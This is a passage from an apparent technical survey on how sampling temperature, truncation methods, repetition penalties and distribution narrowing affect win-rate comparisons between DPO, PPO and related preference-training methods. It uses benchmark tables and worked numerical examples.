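PPO leads TUR-DPO by 0.4 points at temperature 0.3, by 0.6 at 0.5 and by 0.1 at 0.7, but TUR-DPO leads by 1.1 at 0.9. The table has no error bars, but a win rate of 67% on 2,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.05 points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of up to 1.5 points. Using the same prompts for both methods reduces the error in the difference. All four gaps are still small enough to be chance, so the curves may not really cross.

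The paper's main table gives TUR-DPO 67.9% and DPO 65.5% on HH, which matches the row for temperature 0.5 in the sweep. That choice is fair because all three methods did best at 0.5, and PPO's lead over TUR-DPO is larger there than at any other temperature tested. The paper could have reported a win for TUR-DPO by using 0.9 instead.

PPO led DPO by 2.8, 3.0, 3.1 and 2.8 points at the four temperatures, so a comparison at any one of them would have given the same answer. PPO also lost about as much as DPO between 0.5 and 0.9, 4.5 points against 4.3. The three papers that test PPO at several temperatures therefore disagree about how it responds to higher ones. It lost much more than DPO in the 2023 paper, less in the 2025 paper, and about the same in the 2026 paper. The simplest reading is that the response depends on the particular PPO model, so knowing only that a model was trained with PPO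 is not enough to predict it.

### Sixteen samples against one greedy response

Song and colleagues tested the question on more models and tasks. Their models are from 2023 and 2024, so the individual scores are out of date, but few studies address the question so directly. They ran AlpacaEval 2 as they had run Arena-Hard, with one greedy run and 16 runs at temperature 1 for each model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are length-controlled, and the brackets give the standard deviation between single sampled runs:

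| Model | AlpacaEval 2, greedy | AlpacaEval 2, T = 1 | Arena-Hard, greedy | Arena-Hard, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.6% | 50.1% (0.76) | 80.1% | 75.2% (1.31) |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 34.9% | 35.0% (0.99) | 42.8% | 40.9% (1.82) |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 29.2% (0.88) | 23.5% | 18.4% (0.71) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 23.1% | 24.1% (0.91) | 32.8% | 27.0% (1.25) |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 19.1% (2.51) | 23.7% | 16.1% (0.87) |
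| Yi-1.5-6B | 17.5% | 18.0% (0.91) | 13.7% | 11.8% (0.88) |
| Mistral-7B | 15.4% | 13.0% (1.02) | 12.5% | 12.6% (0.57) |

Sampling scored higher than greedy decoding for six of the seven models on AlpacaEval and lower for six of the seven on Arena-Hard. The evidence for the Arena-Hard pattern is much stronger. A greedy run has one response per prompt, so it is reasonable to compare its distance from the sampled average with the spread of single sampled runs. On Arena-Hard, sampling lowered Qwen's score by nearly nine standard deviations and Llama's by seven. On AlpacaEval, only Llama gained more than two standard deviations from sampling, Mistral lost more than two, and the other five models' scores differed little between the two settings.

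Song and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks disagree because their prompts differ in type and difficulty. About half of AlpacaEval's prompts ask for information, while more than half of Arena-Hard's involve coding and debugging. AlpacaEval's prompts are also easier. Their results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, help to separate the two explanations because each type of task has its own score. On coding, sampling lowered Llama's score by 8.1 points, Qwen's by 10.8 and Yi-1.5-6B's by 3.9. On requests for information or advice, it still lowered them by 1.6, 8.1 and 2.3. If the type of task were the whole explanation, sampling should have helped there, so difficulty probably matters too. On creative tasks, Llama's and Yi's scores barely changed, but Qwen's fell by 8.2 points.

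Qwen and Llama swap places on Arena-Hard because Qwen does worse under sampling. Qwen leads by 0.2 points with greedy decoding, which is practically a tie, but trails by 2.3 points at temperature 1. Given the standard deviations in the table, and assuming independent errors, Llama would score higher in about 98 of 100 comparisons between single sampled runs of each model. The switch in decoding therefore turned a practical tie into a clear lead for Llama, which is a smaller change than reversing a clear lead.

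The same two models came closer to a full reversal on WildBench. Qwen led by 3.1 points with greedy decoding (32.7 to 29.6) and trailed by 2.4 when sampled (23.8 to 26.2). These are judge scores, not win rates, and they vary more from run to run, with standard deviations of 2.13 for Qwen and 1.65 for Llama, so the greedy lead is uncertain. But the gap between the models shifted in the same direction on two sets of prompts, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one benchmark.

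Song and colleagues measured how common reversals are by computing Kendall's τ between the greedy and sampled rankings. Without ties, τ is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.916 on AlpacaEval and 0.872 on Arena-Hard, compared with 0.714 on GSM8K's maths problems and 0.778 on HumanEval's programming problems.

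These values also provide some evidence about preference training. Besides the seven models in the table, Song and colleagues ran six versions of Llama-3-8B that the SimPO team had trained with DPO, SimPO and four other methods. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and a τ of 0.872 corresponds to five swaps among them. Two of those swaps are in the table, Qwen with Llama and Yi-1.5-6B with Mistral. If the ranking covered all 13 models, each of the other three swaps involved at least one preference-tuned model. On AlpacaEval, the seven models in the table keep the same order, so any swap there also involved a preference-tuned model.

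Changes in length do not explain these results, although sampled responses were usually a little longer. On AlpacaEval, Llama's average length rose from 417 to 435 and Mistral's from 323 to 372, yet Llama's win rate went up and Mistral's went down. Qwen's responses became slightly shorter, and its win rate rose. On Arena-Hard, sampling lengthened Qwen's responses by 4% and shortened Llama's by 3%, and both lost heavily. Length could still distort a win rate that isn't corrected for it, since the AlpacaEval judge favours long answers. A model whose responses grow by 15%, as Mistral's did, might then appear to gain from a higher temperature.

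Model size does not predict the effect either. The smaller Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, also did slightly better with sampling on AlpacaEval, though they won only 1% to 3% of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, sampling lowered the score of Yi-1.5-9B by 5.8 points, but those of the 6B and 34B versions by only 1.9 each.

The sweeps suggest that temperature often changes the margin between two models but seldom which one wins. The winner changes mostly when the models are close or when one is unusually sensitive to temperature, as Qwen2-7B was. Papers on DPO variants often compare methods a few points apart, where temperature is most likely to change the winner.

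### Truncation at the hot end

Song and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose slightly with temperature. At 1.5, the model did poorly on GSM8K and HumanEval but still fairly well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Judging open-ended responses seems to penalize high temperature less than scoring against one right answer does.

What happens at such temperatures depends heavily on truncation, and nucleus sampling gives less protection there than one might expect. Suppose that at some step one sound token competes with 50,000 bad ones, and that its score is 16 higher than each of theirs:

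| Temperature | Probability of the sound token | With top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 6% | 6% |

At temperature 1, the sound token is the only token in the nucleus. At 1.5, it has less than half of the probability, so the nucleus must include about nine-tenths of the bad tokens to reach 95%. Top-p therefore removes few bad tokens at the higher temperature, where they are more likely to be sampled. If the program truncated before applying temperature, only the sound token would remain at any temperature.

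Min-p, which keeps tokens whose probability is at least a fraction p of the most likely token's, works better at high temperatures. If a token's probability relative to the most likely token is r at temperature 1, it becomes r^(1/T) at temperature T, so min-p keeps the token when r is at least p^T. With p at 0.1, the cutoff for r falls from 0.1 at temperature 1 to 0.01 at temperature 2. The bad tokens in the example have a relative probability of about one in nine million, so min-p removes them all at each of the three temperatures. A real vocabulary also has many mediocre tokens between the good and bad ones, and min-p keeps more of them as the temperature rises.

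Xue, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truncation*, compared six methods of choosing candidate tokens at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. One was their own, ME-Decoding, which favours likely tokens but leaves out those too similar in meaning to tokens it has already picked. Here is the accuracy of two of their models on GSM8K:

| Method | Model | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
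| Top-p | Phi-4-mini | 80.1% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| Top-p | Qwen3-4B | 68.0% | 55.2% | 21.0% |
| Min-p | Phi-4-mini | 79.7% | 70.8% | 30.9% |
| Min-p | Qwen3-4B | 70.7% | 62.0% | 54.1% |
| ME-Decoding | Phi-4-mini | 84.1% | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| ME-Decoding | Qwen3-4B | 80.7% | 79.8% | 80.1% |

With top-p, Phi leads by 12 points at temperature 1.0 and trails by 43 at 1.5. With min-p, it still leads at 1.5 and falls behind only at 2.0. With ME-Decoding, it leads at all three temperatures. Whether and where the two curves cross therefore depends on the truncation method, so a temperature curve means little unless the paper also states that method.

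With top-p sampling at temperature 2.0, scores on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 31.3% to 15.4% for Phi and from 25.9% to 14.1% for Mistral-7B. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so many of the responses at that temperature probably contained no readable answer.

These figures are accuracies, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that win rates would fall later and less steeply as temperature rises. Ordinary win-rate comparisons are also at less risk because most use a temperature of 1 or below. But truncation can matter at those temperatures too. The large losses on Arena-Hard came from sampling without truncation, and a top-p of 0.95 might have prevented some of them.

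### The repetition penalty

A repetition penalty can also change a temperature curve. The usual version divides the score of any token that has already appeared, in the prompt or in the response, by a fixed number (or multiplies it, if the score is negative). Suppose a token that has already appeared has a score of 10 and a new one has 9. Between the two, the old token has a 73% chance of being sampled at temperature 1. A penalty of 1.2 lowers its score to 8.3 and its chance to 34%. Greedy decoding would switch to the new token, so the penalty matters at temperature 0 as well.

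Song and colleagues tried repetition penalties from 0.8 to 1.2 on Llama-3-8B, where 1.0 means no penalty and lower values encourage repetition. In most cases 1.0 was about the best. On AlpacaEval, 1.2 did marginally better, while 0.9 did better on GSM8K, presumably because solving a maths problem means repeating the numbers in the question. A penalty might also hurt summaries, which need to reuse words from the post.

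They suggest that the small gain on AlpacaEval came from GPT judges' preference for short answers. That is doubtful, because Dubois and colleagues found that the AlpacaEval judge favoured long ones. The penalty may simply have removed some repetition. Whatever the reason, applying a penalty to only one of two models would make their decoding differ even if both ran at the same temperature.

### Cost, crossings and the choice of range

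Cost is the most practical objection to reporting the whole curve, and Song and colleagues give it as the reason most evaluations use one output per prompt. For a study the size of the *SimPO* paper, testing at five temperatures would raise the number of AlpacaEval 2 judgments for each starting model from 8,050 to 40,250.

A rough curve can take far fewer judgments than a full one. An evaluator could assign each prompt one of five temperatures, so that 805 prompts provide 161 judgments at each. Each point would be noisy, but the average over the range would be about as precise as a full run at one temperature. An evaluator could also test only the two ends of the range, which takes twice as many judgments as a run at one temperature. If the same model leads clearly at both ends, the other could lead in between only if the curves crossed twice, which seems unlikely for most pairs.

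Proving that two curves cross takes far more prompts than drawing them. Between temperatures of 0.5 and 0.9, the gap between PPO and TUR-DPO changed by 1.7 points. With independent errors, a change that small would need about 12,000 prompts to reach twice its standard error, six times as many as *TUR-DPO* used. Reusing the same prompts would lower the number. Supporters of curves can reply that few readers need such proof. Someone choosing between the two methods learns enough from seeing that they are within about a point of each other at every temperature tested.

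When the curves cross, there is also no overall winner. Averaging each curve over the temperatures doesn't settle the comparison here, because PPO and TUR-DPO both average 66.8%. A weighted average favours TUR-DPO if it leans towards 0.9 and PPO if it leans towards 0.5. Such an average is valid in principle, because it is the win rate of a system that picks its temperature at random with those weights, and so it meets Zhang and Ranganath's conditions. But the weights should reflect how people will run the model. A company that decodes at 0.5 needs only the row for that temperature. If one curve lies above the other throughout, the same model wins under any weighting.

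The objection about range is harder to answer, since researchers who report a curve still decide where it starts and stops. If the TUR-DPO sweep had ended at 0.7, PPO would have led at every temperature. Xue and colleagues start at 1.0 and summarise each decoding method by its average over three models and three temperatures, which gives ME-Decoding 72.7% on GSM8K and top-p 34.3%. At temperature 1.0 alone, the averages over the three models are 73.4% and 65.7%. Including 1.5 and 2.0 raises the lead from about 8 points to 38, although few people would use top-p at a temperature of 2 to solve maths problems. The range makes sense for a paper about decoding at high temperatures, but readers can learn little about ordinary use from the average.

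The usual advice is to fix the temperature range before seeing the results. For chat models, 0 to 1 is a natural choice because it includes greedy decoding at 0, the model's unmodified probabilities at 1, and most recommended settings. Researchers can still test higher temperatures if they report them separately and keep them from dominating an average. A range also leaves less room for favouritism than a single temperature. There are many possible reasons for reporting only 0.7, but readers who see a curve stop there are likely to ask what happened at 1.

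## Whether a tuned model's gain is only a narrower distribution

A temperature curve shows how far a tuned model is ahead of the SFT model, but not why. Preference training usually narrows a model's distribution, and so does lowering the temperature. If training did nothing else, sampling the SFT model at a lower temperature would give the same gain without preference training.

The three views on fair decoding depend heavily on this question. If the whole gain comes from narrowing, a comparison at a shared temperature of 1 will show a gain, a comparison of each model at its best temperature will show none, and the two models' curves will meet as the temperature falls to 0. If training instead changes which responses are most likely, the gain should remain at low temperatures, and the choice of setting matters less.

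The narrowing is well documented. Song and colleagues found that preference training reduces the variation between samples. Mikhaylovskiy (2026) provides a different kind of evidence in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, which presents a way to estimate the temperature of a finished text. The estimate is the temperature at which the text's tokens have the same total score as the model's own samples would have on average. When one model was used to estimate the temperature of another's text, some fine-tuned models consistently gave estimates that were too high, but no base model did. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to the narrower distributions of fine-tuned models, especially reasoning models. Ordinary text gets a higher temperature estimate when it is measured against a narrower distribution.

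### Cooling as a kind of training

The best possible model under the objective behind PPO and DPO, π*, gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). Suppose an evaluator could apply temperature to whole responses, by raising the probability of each one to the power 1/T and rescaling. The result would be

π*_T(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1/T) · exp(r(x, y) / (βT))

Sampling the tuned model at a temperature T below 1 therefore sharpens the SFT distribution it started from and also replaces β with βT, which gives the reward more weight. In their 2023 human study, Rafailov and colleagues trained a DPO model with β = 0.5 and sampled it at a temperature of 0.25. In this idealised version, it would behave like a model trained with β = 0.125, starting from an SFT model with every probability raised to the fourth power.

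The same step applied to the SFT model alone gives

π_ref(y | x)^(1/T) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[ (1/T − 1) · log π_ref(y | x) ]

This has the same form as the optimum above, with β(1/T − 1) · log π_ref(y | x) as the reward. Sampling the SFT model below temperature 1 is therefore equivalent to training it with a reward for responses it already gives high probability. If the judge's preferences follow the SFT model's log-probabilities, preference training adds nothing beyond what lowering the temperature does.

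Training and a lower sampling temperature probably reduce some of the same faults. A response with a wrong name or a nonsensical ending usually contains an unlikely token, so both make it rarer. They differ on the SFT model's routine faults, such as copying whole sentences from a post, because a lower temperature makes those more common.

Zhang and Ranganath point out that fine-tuning on chosen responses can't raise the win rate if the starting model's responses are all equally preferred. Lowering the sampling temperature can't either, because it only redistributes probability among those responses.

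The formula implies a lot of narrowing. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of two responses, one of which 80% of people prefer. If the SFT model finds them equally likely and β is 0.1, the optimal model gives the preferred response odds of (0.8/0.2)¹⁰, or about a million to one. If β is 0.5, the odds are only 16 to 1.

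Trained models don't seem to follow the theory closely. A smaller β should produce a narrower distribution, so the model should lose less at temperature 1. Yet on TL;DR, Wu and colleagues' DPO model did much worse at temperature 1 than Rafailov and colleagues' model. If Wu and colleagues used their smaller default β, at least one of the two models was probably far from its theoretical optimum.

### From whole responses to tokens

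Real decoding programs apply temperature to one token at a time. For a response of n tokens, the probability becomes

∏ π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)^(1/T) / Z_i

where Z_i is a separate rescaling factor at each step. It depends on the tokens already chosen, so it differs between responses, whereas whole-response tempering uses one factor for the entire prompt. As Slocum and colleagues note, whole-response tempering keeps all responses in the same order of probability, and token-by-token tempering does not.

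In the earlier example, the two responses that start with X have probabilities of 0.3 each, and the only one that starts with Y has 0.4. At T = 0.5, whole-response tempering raises the Y response from 40% to 47%. Token-by-token tempering lowers it to 31%, which makes it the least likely response instead of the most likely. This happens because the first step depends only on the totals for X and Y, 0.6 and 0.4, and not on how the probability after X later splits.

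Lowering the sampling temperature of an SFT model is only roughly equivalent to training it with a reward for likelihood. The two are exactly equivalent when a single token decides the response, but they can differ more in long responses with many branches.

### Two responses and two starting points

A small example shows what temperature can and can't reproduce. Suppose a prompt has a good response, which beats the reference 70% of the time, and a bad one, which beats it 30% of the time. A single token decides between them. The SFT model gives the good response a probability of 0.6, and training raises this to 0.8. At temperature 1, the SFT model's win rate is 54% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%), and the tuned model's is 62%.

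On a second prompt with the same two win rates, the SFT model assigns the good response a probability of only 0.4, lower than that of the bad response. Training multiplies the odds of the good response by about 2.7, as before, which raises its probability to 0.64.

| Temperature | Prompt 1, SFT | Prompt 1, tuned | Prompt 2, SFT | Prompt 2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 62% | 46% | 56% |
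| 0.5 | 58% | 68% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.29 | 62% | 70% | 38% | 65% |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 70% |

On prompt 1, the SFT model at a temperature of about 0.29 has exactly the same distribution as the tuned model at 1. The gap between the two models grows from 8 points at temperature 1 to 10 at 0.5, then disappears with greedy decoding. An evaluator who tested only temperatures 1 and 0.5 would conclude that the gain was robust.

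On prompt 2, training has changed which response is more likely, which changing the temperature cannot do. Lowering the SFT model's temperature reduces its win rate. Raising it moves the win rate towards 50%, which is still below the tuned model's 56%. With greedy decoding, the gap between the two models is 40 points.

A real benchmark contains prompts of both kinds. If four-fifths are like prompt 1 and one-fifth like prompt 2, the SFT model scores 52.4% at temperature 1 and the tuned model 60.7%. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), they score 62% and 70%. The gap is about 8 points in both cases, but at temperature 1 most of it comes from prompts like prompt 1, while at temperature 0 all of it comes from prompts like prompt 2.

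In this mixture, the greedy SFT model also beats the tuned model at temperature 1, by 62% to 60.7%. That would be useful to know for someone who runs the tuned model at temperature 1. It wouldn't show that training was worthless, because the tuned model is 8 points ahead when its temperature is lowered too.

### Entropy and win rates on HH

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* has the most detailed measurements of entropy and win rate together. It compares 13 preference-training losses on the HH dialogues. Every training run starts from the same SFT version of Pythia-2.8B and uses the same learning rate and a β of 0.1.

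The losses belong to three families that generalise DPO. f-DPO replaces the KL penalty with another measure of the distance between distributions. f-PO treats DPO as matching the model to its theoretical optimum and changes how the loss measures the mismatch. Bregman preference optimization (BPO), the paper's own method, fits the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. In theory, BPO has the same optimum as DPO and differs only in how much weight each pair gets during training. In its main version, SBA, the setting λ controls how strongly training concentrates on pairs the model already ranks confidently.

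The researchers sampled at temperature 1 and had GPT-4 judge 100 test prompts, each in both orders. They estimated entropy from five samples per prompt. The table runs from the widest distribution to the narrowest:

| Training | Entropy | Win rate against chosen responses | Win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.508 | 33.5% | – |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 3.354 | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| f-DPO, α-divergence | 3.125 | 47.5% | 64.0% |
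| BPO, SBA | 3.010 | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| BPO, LSIF | 2.908 | 50.5% | 72.5% |
| BPO, KLIEP | 2.901 | 48.5% | 71.5% |
| BPO, BA | 2.803 | 51.0% | 75.5% |
| DPO | 2.801 | 48.5% | 71.5% |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | 2.723 | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 2.531 | 54.5% | 76.0% |
| f-PO, Jeffrey | 2.436 | 51.5% | 68.0% |
| f-DPO, χ² | 2.369 | 53.5% | 72.0% |
| f-PO, reverse KL | 2.321 | 49.5% | 70.5% |
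| f-PO, α-divergence | 2.298 | 52.0% | 75.5% |

Every training loss lowered entropy and raised the win rate. DPO cut entropy by a fifth and raised the win rate by 15 points. Forward KL, which penalises a model for dropping anything the SFT model might write, barely changed either. One would expect this pattern if narrowing caused the gain.

Across all 14 models, the correlation between entropy and win rate against the chosen responses is −0.72, but it depends on a few of them. It weakens to −0.21 without SFT and forward KL, and is −0.62 if SBA is left out too. Narrowing the distribution also stopped helping past a certain point. The model with the lowest entropy won 52.0% of its comparisons, and DPO with Jensen–Shannon divergence won the same share, although its entropy was 0.4 higher.

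SBA is the clear exception. It had the highest win rate and a wider distribution than ten of the other twelve tuned models, including DPO. Narrowing alone can't explain its 8.5-point lead over a narrower model.

That lead is uncertain, however. With 100 prompts judged twice, each win rate has a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points, depending on how often the verdicts in the two orders agree. The 57.0% is also the highest of eight SBA results, each with a different value of λ, while DPO has only one result. The eight ranged from 46.0% to 57.0% and averaged 51.8%. SBA may well be better than DPO, but probably by less than 8.5 points.

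The table also lacks a row for the SFT model sampled at a temperature low enough to bring its entropy to about 2.8, which would show how much of DPO's gain comes from narrowing. The researchers chose temperature 1 because it generally gave the best win rate on HH. If that was also true of the SFT model, lowering its temperature would not have helped, and DPO's 15-point gain must come from something other than narrowing.

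### The same losses on TL;DR

For summaries, the researchers trained GPT-J with the best loss from each family and sampled at a temperature of 0.25:

| Training | Entropy | Win rate against chosen summaries | Win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO, χ² | 0.258 | 46.0% | 60.5% |
| DPO | 0.276 | 47.0% | 63.0% |
| f-PO, Jensen–Shannon | 0.302 | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| BPO, SBA | 0.318 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

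Among these models, the win rate rises with entropy, the reverse of the general pattern on HH. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support the idea that the model with the narrowest distribution wins. All four did better at lower sampling temperatures, and BPO led at every temperature tested. If its lead had come only from a narrower distribution, the lead should have shrunk as the other models' temperatures fell.

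The last column is more relevant to the SFT question. Assuming that the SFT summaries were sampled at the same low temperature, DPO still won 63% of comparisons. Some of its advantage therefore remained even when the temperature left little room for further narrowing.

BPO's result is harder to interpret. On TL;DR, the researchers set λ to −0.5, where the method closely resembles DPO. On HH, BPO with that setting won 48.0% of comparisons, almost the same as DPO. A 14-point lead on TL;DR is surprising for such a similar loss, and part of it may be chance because the comparison used only 100 posts.

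### Separating entropy from the rest of training

Two groups have made narrowing a separate control during training. Both start by splitting the KL penalty in two:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) + H(π, π_ref)

The first term rewards entropy, H(π). The second term, the cross-entropy, penalises responses that are unlikely under the SFT model. Standard DPO gives both terms the same weight, so changing β changes both weights together.

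Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the entropy term by a factor α. The optimum becomes

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1/α) · exp( r(x, y) / (αβ) )

which is exactly the tempered DPO optimum with α in place of T. In the loss, the change amounts to replacing β with αβ in front of the trained model's log-probabilities and leaving it alone in front of the SFT model's. They call the method H-DPO.

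They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model three times at each value of α. Entropy at temperature 1 fell from 1.718 at α = 1.2 to 1.323 for standard DPO and 0.977 at α = 0.8. They then tested how well the narrower models did on four tasks:

| α | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 |
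| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 |

Slightly narrowing the distribution raised scores on every task, though the gain on GSM8K was about as large as the variation between runs. Narrowing it further helped less, and on HumanEval it lowered the score. These tasks are scored against correct answers or fixed rules, so win rates might respond differently.

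Omura and colleagues also came close to making the comparison that is missing for HH. On MMLU-Pro, they ran each model at a range of temperatures and plotted its score against temperature and then against its measured entropy. In the first plot, the scores of models with a smaller α fell less as the temperature rose, partly because their entropy stayed low. But in the second plot, these models had more entropy than standard DPO at the same score, so the models differed in more than how narrow their distributions were.

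This is a little puzzling, because under the formula α and temperature should have the same effect if training reaches its optimum and temperature acts on whole responses. The remaining difference must come from imperfect training, token-by-token decoding, or both. Omura and colleagues argue for training the narrower model directly, since nothing guarantees that a DPO model sampled at a lower temperature is optimal for DPO's objective. They are right about the lack of a guarantee, but in the idealised case that model would be optimal for their own objective.

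Slocum and colleagues instead compared two ways of widening a model's distribution, through training and through a higher sampling temperature. Their training method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy extra weight to make responses more varied, and the ratio of its two coefficients acts as a whole-response temperature. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH with this method and with ordinary DPO, and sampled the DPO model at temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They paired each of three quality measures, including the Arena-Hard win rate, with each of three diversity measures. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO at these temperatures on all nine pairs. It was best on six when DPO used top-p, top-k or min-p.

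At a temperature of 1.4, one of DPO's two-sentence stories about a doctor broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning still produced readable stories at a whole-response temperature of 2. The experiment confirms that token-by-token temperature can be a poor substitute for a change in training. But it covers only temperatures of 1 and above, where the main risk is sampling bad tokens. Cooling reduces that risk, so a cooled SFT model may match a further-trained model better than a heated DPO model does.

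### What survives greedy decoding

If a gain comes only from a narrower distribution, it should disappear under greedy decoding, because both models then take their most likely token at every step. Arena-Hard is a good test of this because papers that follow SimPO's settings decode greedily there. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 22.3% of comparisons before further preference training, 35.2% after DPO, 36.5% after SimPO and 38.0% after BPO. Mistral-7B won 1.3% after SFT and 10.4% after DPO.

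These gains must come from changes in which token is most likely. Longer answers might account for part of Mistral's gain, because its average response on AlpacaEval 2 grew from 914 characters to 1,477 with DPO. Length is a poor explanation for Llama's gain, because its average response grew only from 1,920 characters to 2,000 with DPO and became shorter with SimPO. Avoiding repetition loops could also account for part of the gain, as in Haldar and colleagues' greedy comparisons.

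By contrast, in the 2023 human study of TL;DR summaries, sampling the PPO model at a low temperature mattered far more than preference training did. Short summaries leave less room for improvement than the technical questions in Arena-Hard, and the training data and methods also differ, so there is no reason to expect the same answer for every model.

The clearest recent demonstration of what temperature can't do uses a task that doesn't involve preferences. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked models for a random number from a stated distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4. Models do this badly and tend to repeat the same few numbers. The researchers fine-tuned 12 models on such requests, using the exact target probabilities in one method and samples from the target in the other.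 They then tested the models on 12 families of distributions absent from the training data.

The original models were also run at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5, as an alternative that takes less compute than fine-tuning. Error was the average distance between the sampled numbers and the target, as a share of the target's usual range. For Qwen3-14B, the error fell from 0.246 at temperature 1 to 0.209 at temperature 3. The fine-tuned versions had errors of 0.097 and 0.116 at temperature 1, and almost all of their answers were valid numbers. At temperature 3, no original model gave a valid number more than 30% of the time.

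Baldelli and colleagues then gave the original models an unfair advantage by picking the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results. The original models still did worse than both fine-tuned versions in 10 of 12 cases. The exceptions were the smallest Qwen and the smallest Gemma, and the small Qwen rarely gave a valid answer at any temperature. As with prompt 2, the reason is that temperature divides all the token scores by the same number. This keeps the tokens in the same order at every step, so probability can't move to an answer that the model ranks low.

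This shows that fine-tuning can change a model's output distribution in ways temperature can't, on a task that requires a wider distribution of a particular shape, but it doesn't show that DPO does so in ordinary conversation, where the judge sees one response at a time and has no target distribution to compare it with.

### A colder baseline

The obvious control is to sweep the SFT model. Let T* be its best temperature. The gain that a paper reports at temperature 1 then splits into two parts:

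W(tuned, 1) − W(SFT, 1) = [W(SFT, T*) − W(SFT, 1)] + [W(tuned, 1) − W(SFT, T*)]

The first bracket is what lowering the temperature alone would have achieved, and the second is what training added when the tuned model runs at temperature 1. On prompt 1, the brackets are 16 and −8 points. On prompt 2, for temperatures up to 1, they are 0 and about 10 points. A negative second bracket means the tuned model needs a lower temperature too, and the evaluator should then compare the two models, each at its best temperature.

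This control needs far fewer judgments than a full sweep of every model because only the SFT model has to be run at extra temperatures. In a study the size of the *SimPO* paper, four extra temperatures would add 3,220 judgments on AlpacaEval 2, an increase of 40%.

Testing a single low temperature would not be enough, because a lower temperature does not always give better results. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that all its models earned their highest reward at a temperature of 0.7, and considerably less at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. Two of its methods, which collect preferences or improve the sampling in several rounds, stayed ahead of a DPO baseline at every temperature, so their advantage evidently came from more than being better suited to one setting.

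A matched-entropy comparison measures only the gain that remains when both distributions are equally narrow. The evaluator lowers the SFT model's temperature until its entropy equals the tuned model's, then compares win rates. On prompt 1, the entropies match at a temperature of 0.29, and the models are identical. On prompt 2, they match at about 0.70. Both models then give their most likely response a probability of 0.64, but the SFT model's most likely response is the bad one. The win rates are 44% for the SFT model and 56% for the tuned model. This gap of 11 points remains because training changed how the model ranks the responses.

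Mikhaylovskiy's estimator could also be used to choose the SFT temperature, though no one seems to have done so. An evaluator could estimate the temperature at which the SFT model would have been most likely to produce the tuned model's responses. On prompt 1, the estimate is again 0.29. On prompt 2, it rises without limit, because no finite temperature makes the SFT model favour the good response. An estimate well above 1 would therefore be a sign that training had changed more than the width of the distribution.

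The method's temperature estimates become unreliable at low temperatures, where different settings produce the same text. This is the range that matters most for a colder SFT model. For some pairs of models, the estimated temperature was almost unrelated to the real one. The estimates were more accurate for models from the same family, so the method may work better for an SFT model and its own tuned version.

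Matching entropy is also imprecise, because an average can hide large differences in where a model is uncertain. One model might have slight uncertainty at every token, while another has many plausible openings but is nearly deterministic after that. Both could have the same entropy per token, yet the same change of temperature would affect them differently. Repetition loops also have very low entropy, so an evaluator who lowers the SFT model's temperature to match a narrow tuned model may cause loops and then credit training with avoiding them.

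## How many responses to sample per prompt

Most evaluators who sample above temperature 0 draw one response per prompt, because each extra response needs another judgment. With one response per prompt, a win rate on AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and many published gaps between DPO and its variants are only two or three points. Extra responses reduce only the part of this error that comes from sampling responses.

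### Prompt noise and response noise

A measured win rate can miss the true one because the benchmark's prompts happen to suit the model, or because the sampled responses happen to be better than its usual ones. Let p be the model's probability of winning on one prompt, averaged over the responses it might give at the chosen decoding settings. Some prompts are easier to win than others, so p varies between prompts. With N prompts drawn independently from a large population and K independent responses to each, the variance of the measured win rate is

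Var(p)/N + E[p(1 − p)]/(NK)

Var(p) is the variance of p across prompts, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average across prompts of p(1 − p), the variance of a single win-or-loss verdict. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this split for evaluations in general, and *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives the same formula for answers marked right or wrong. Increasing N reduces both parts, but increasing K reduces only the response noise.

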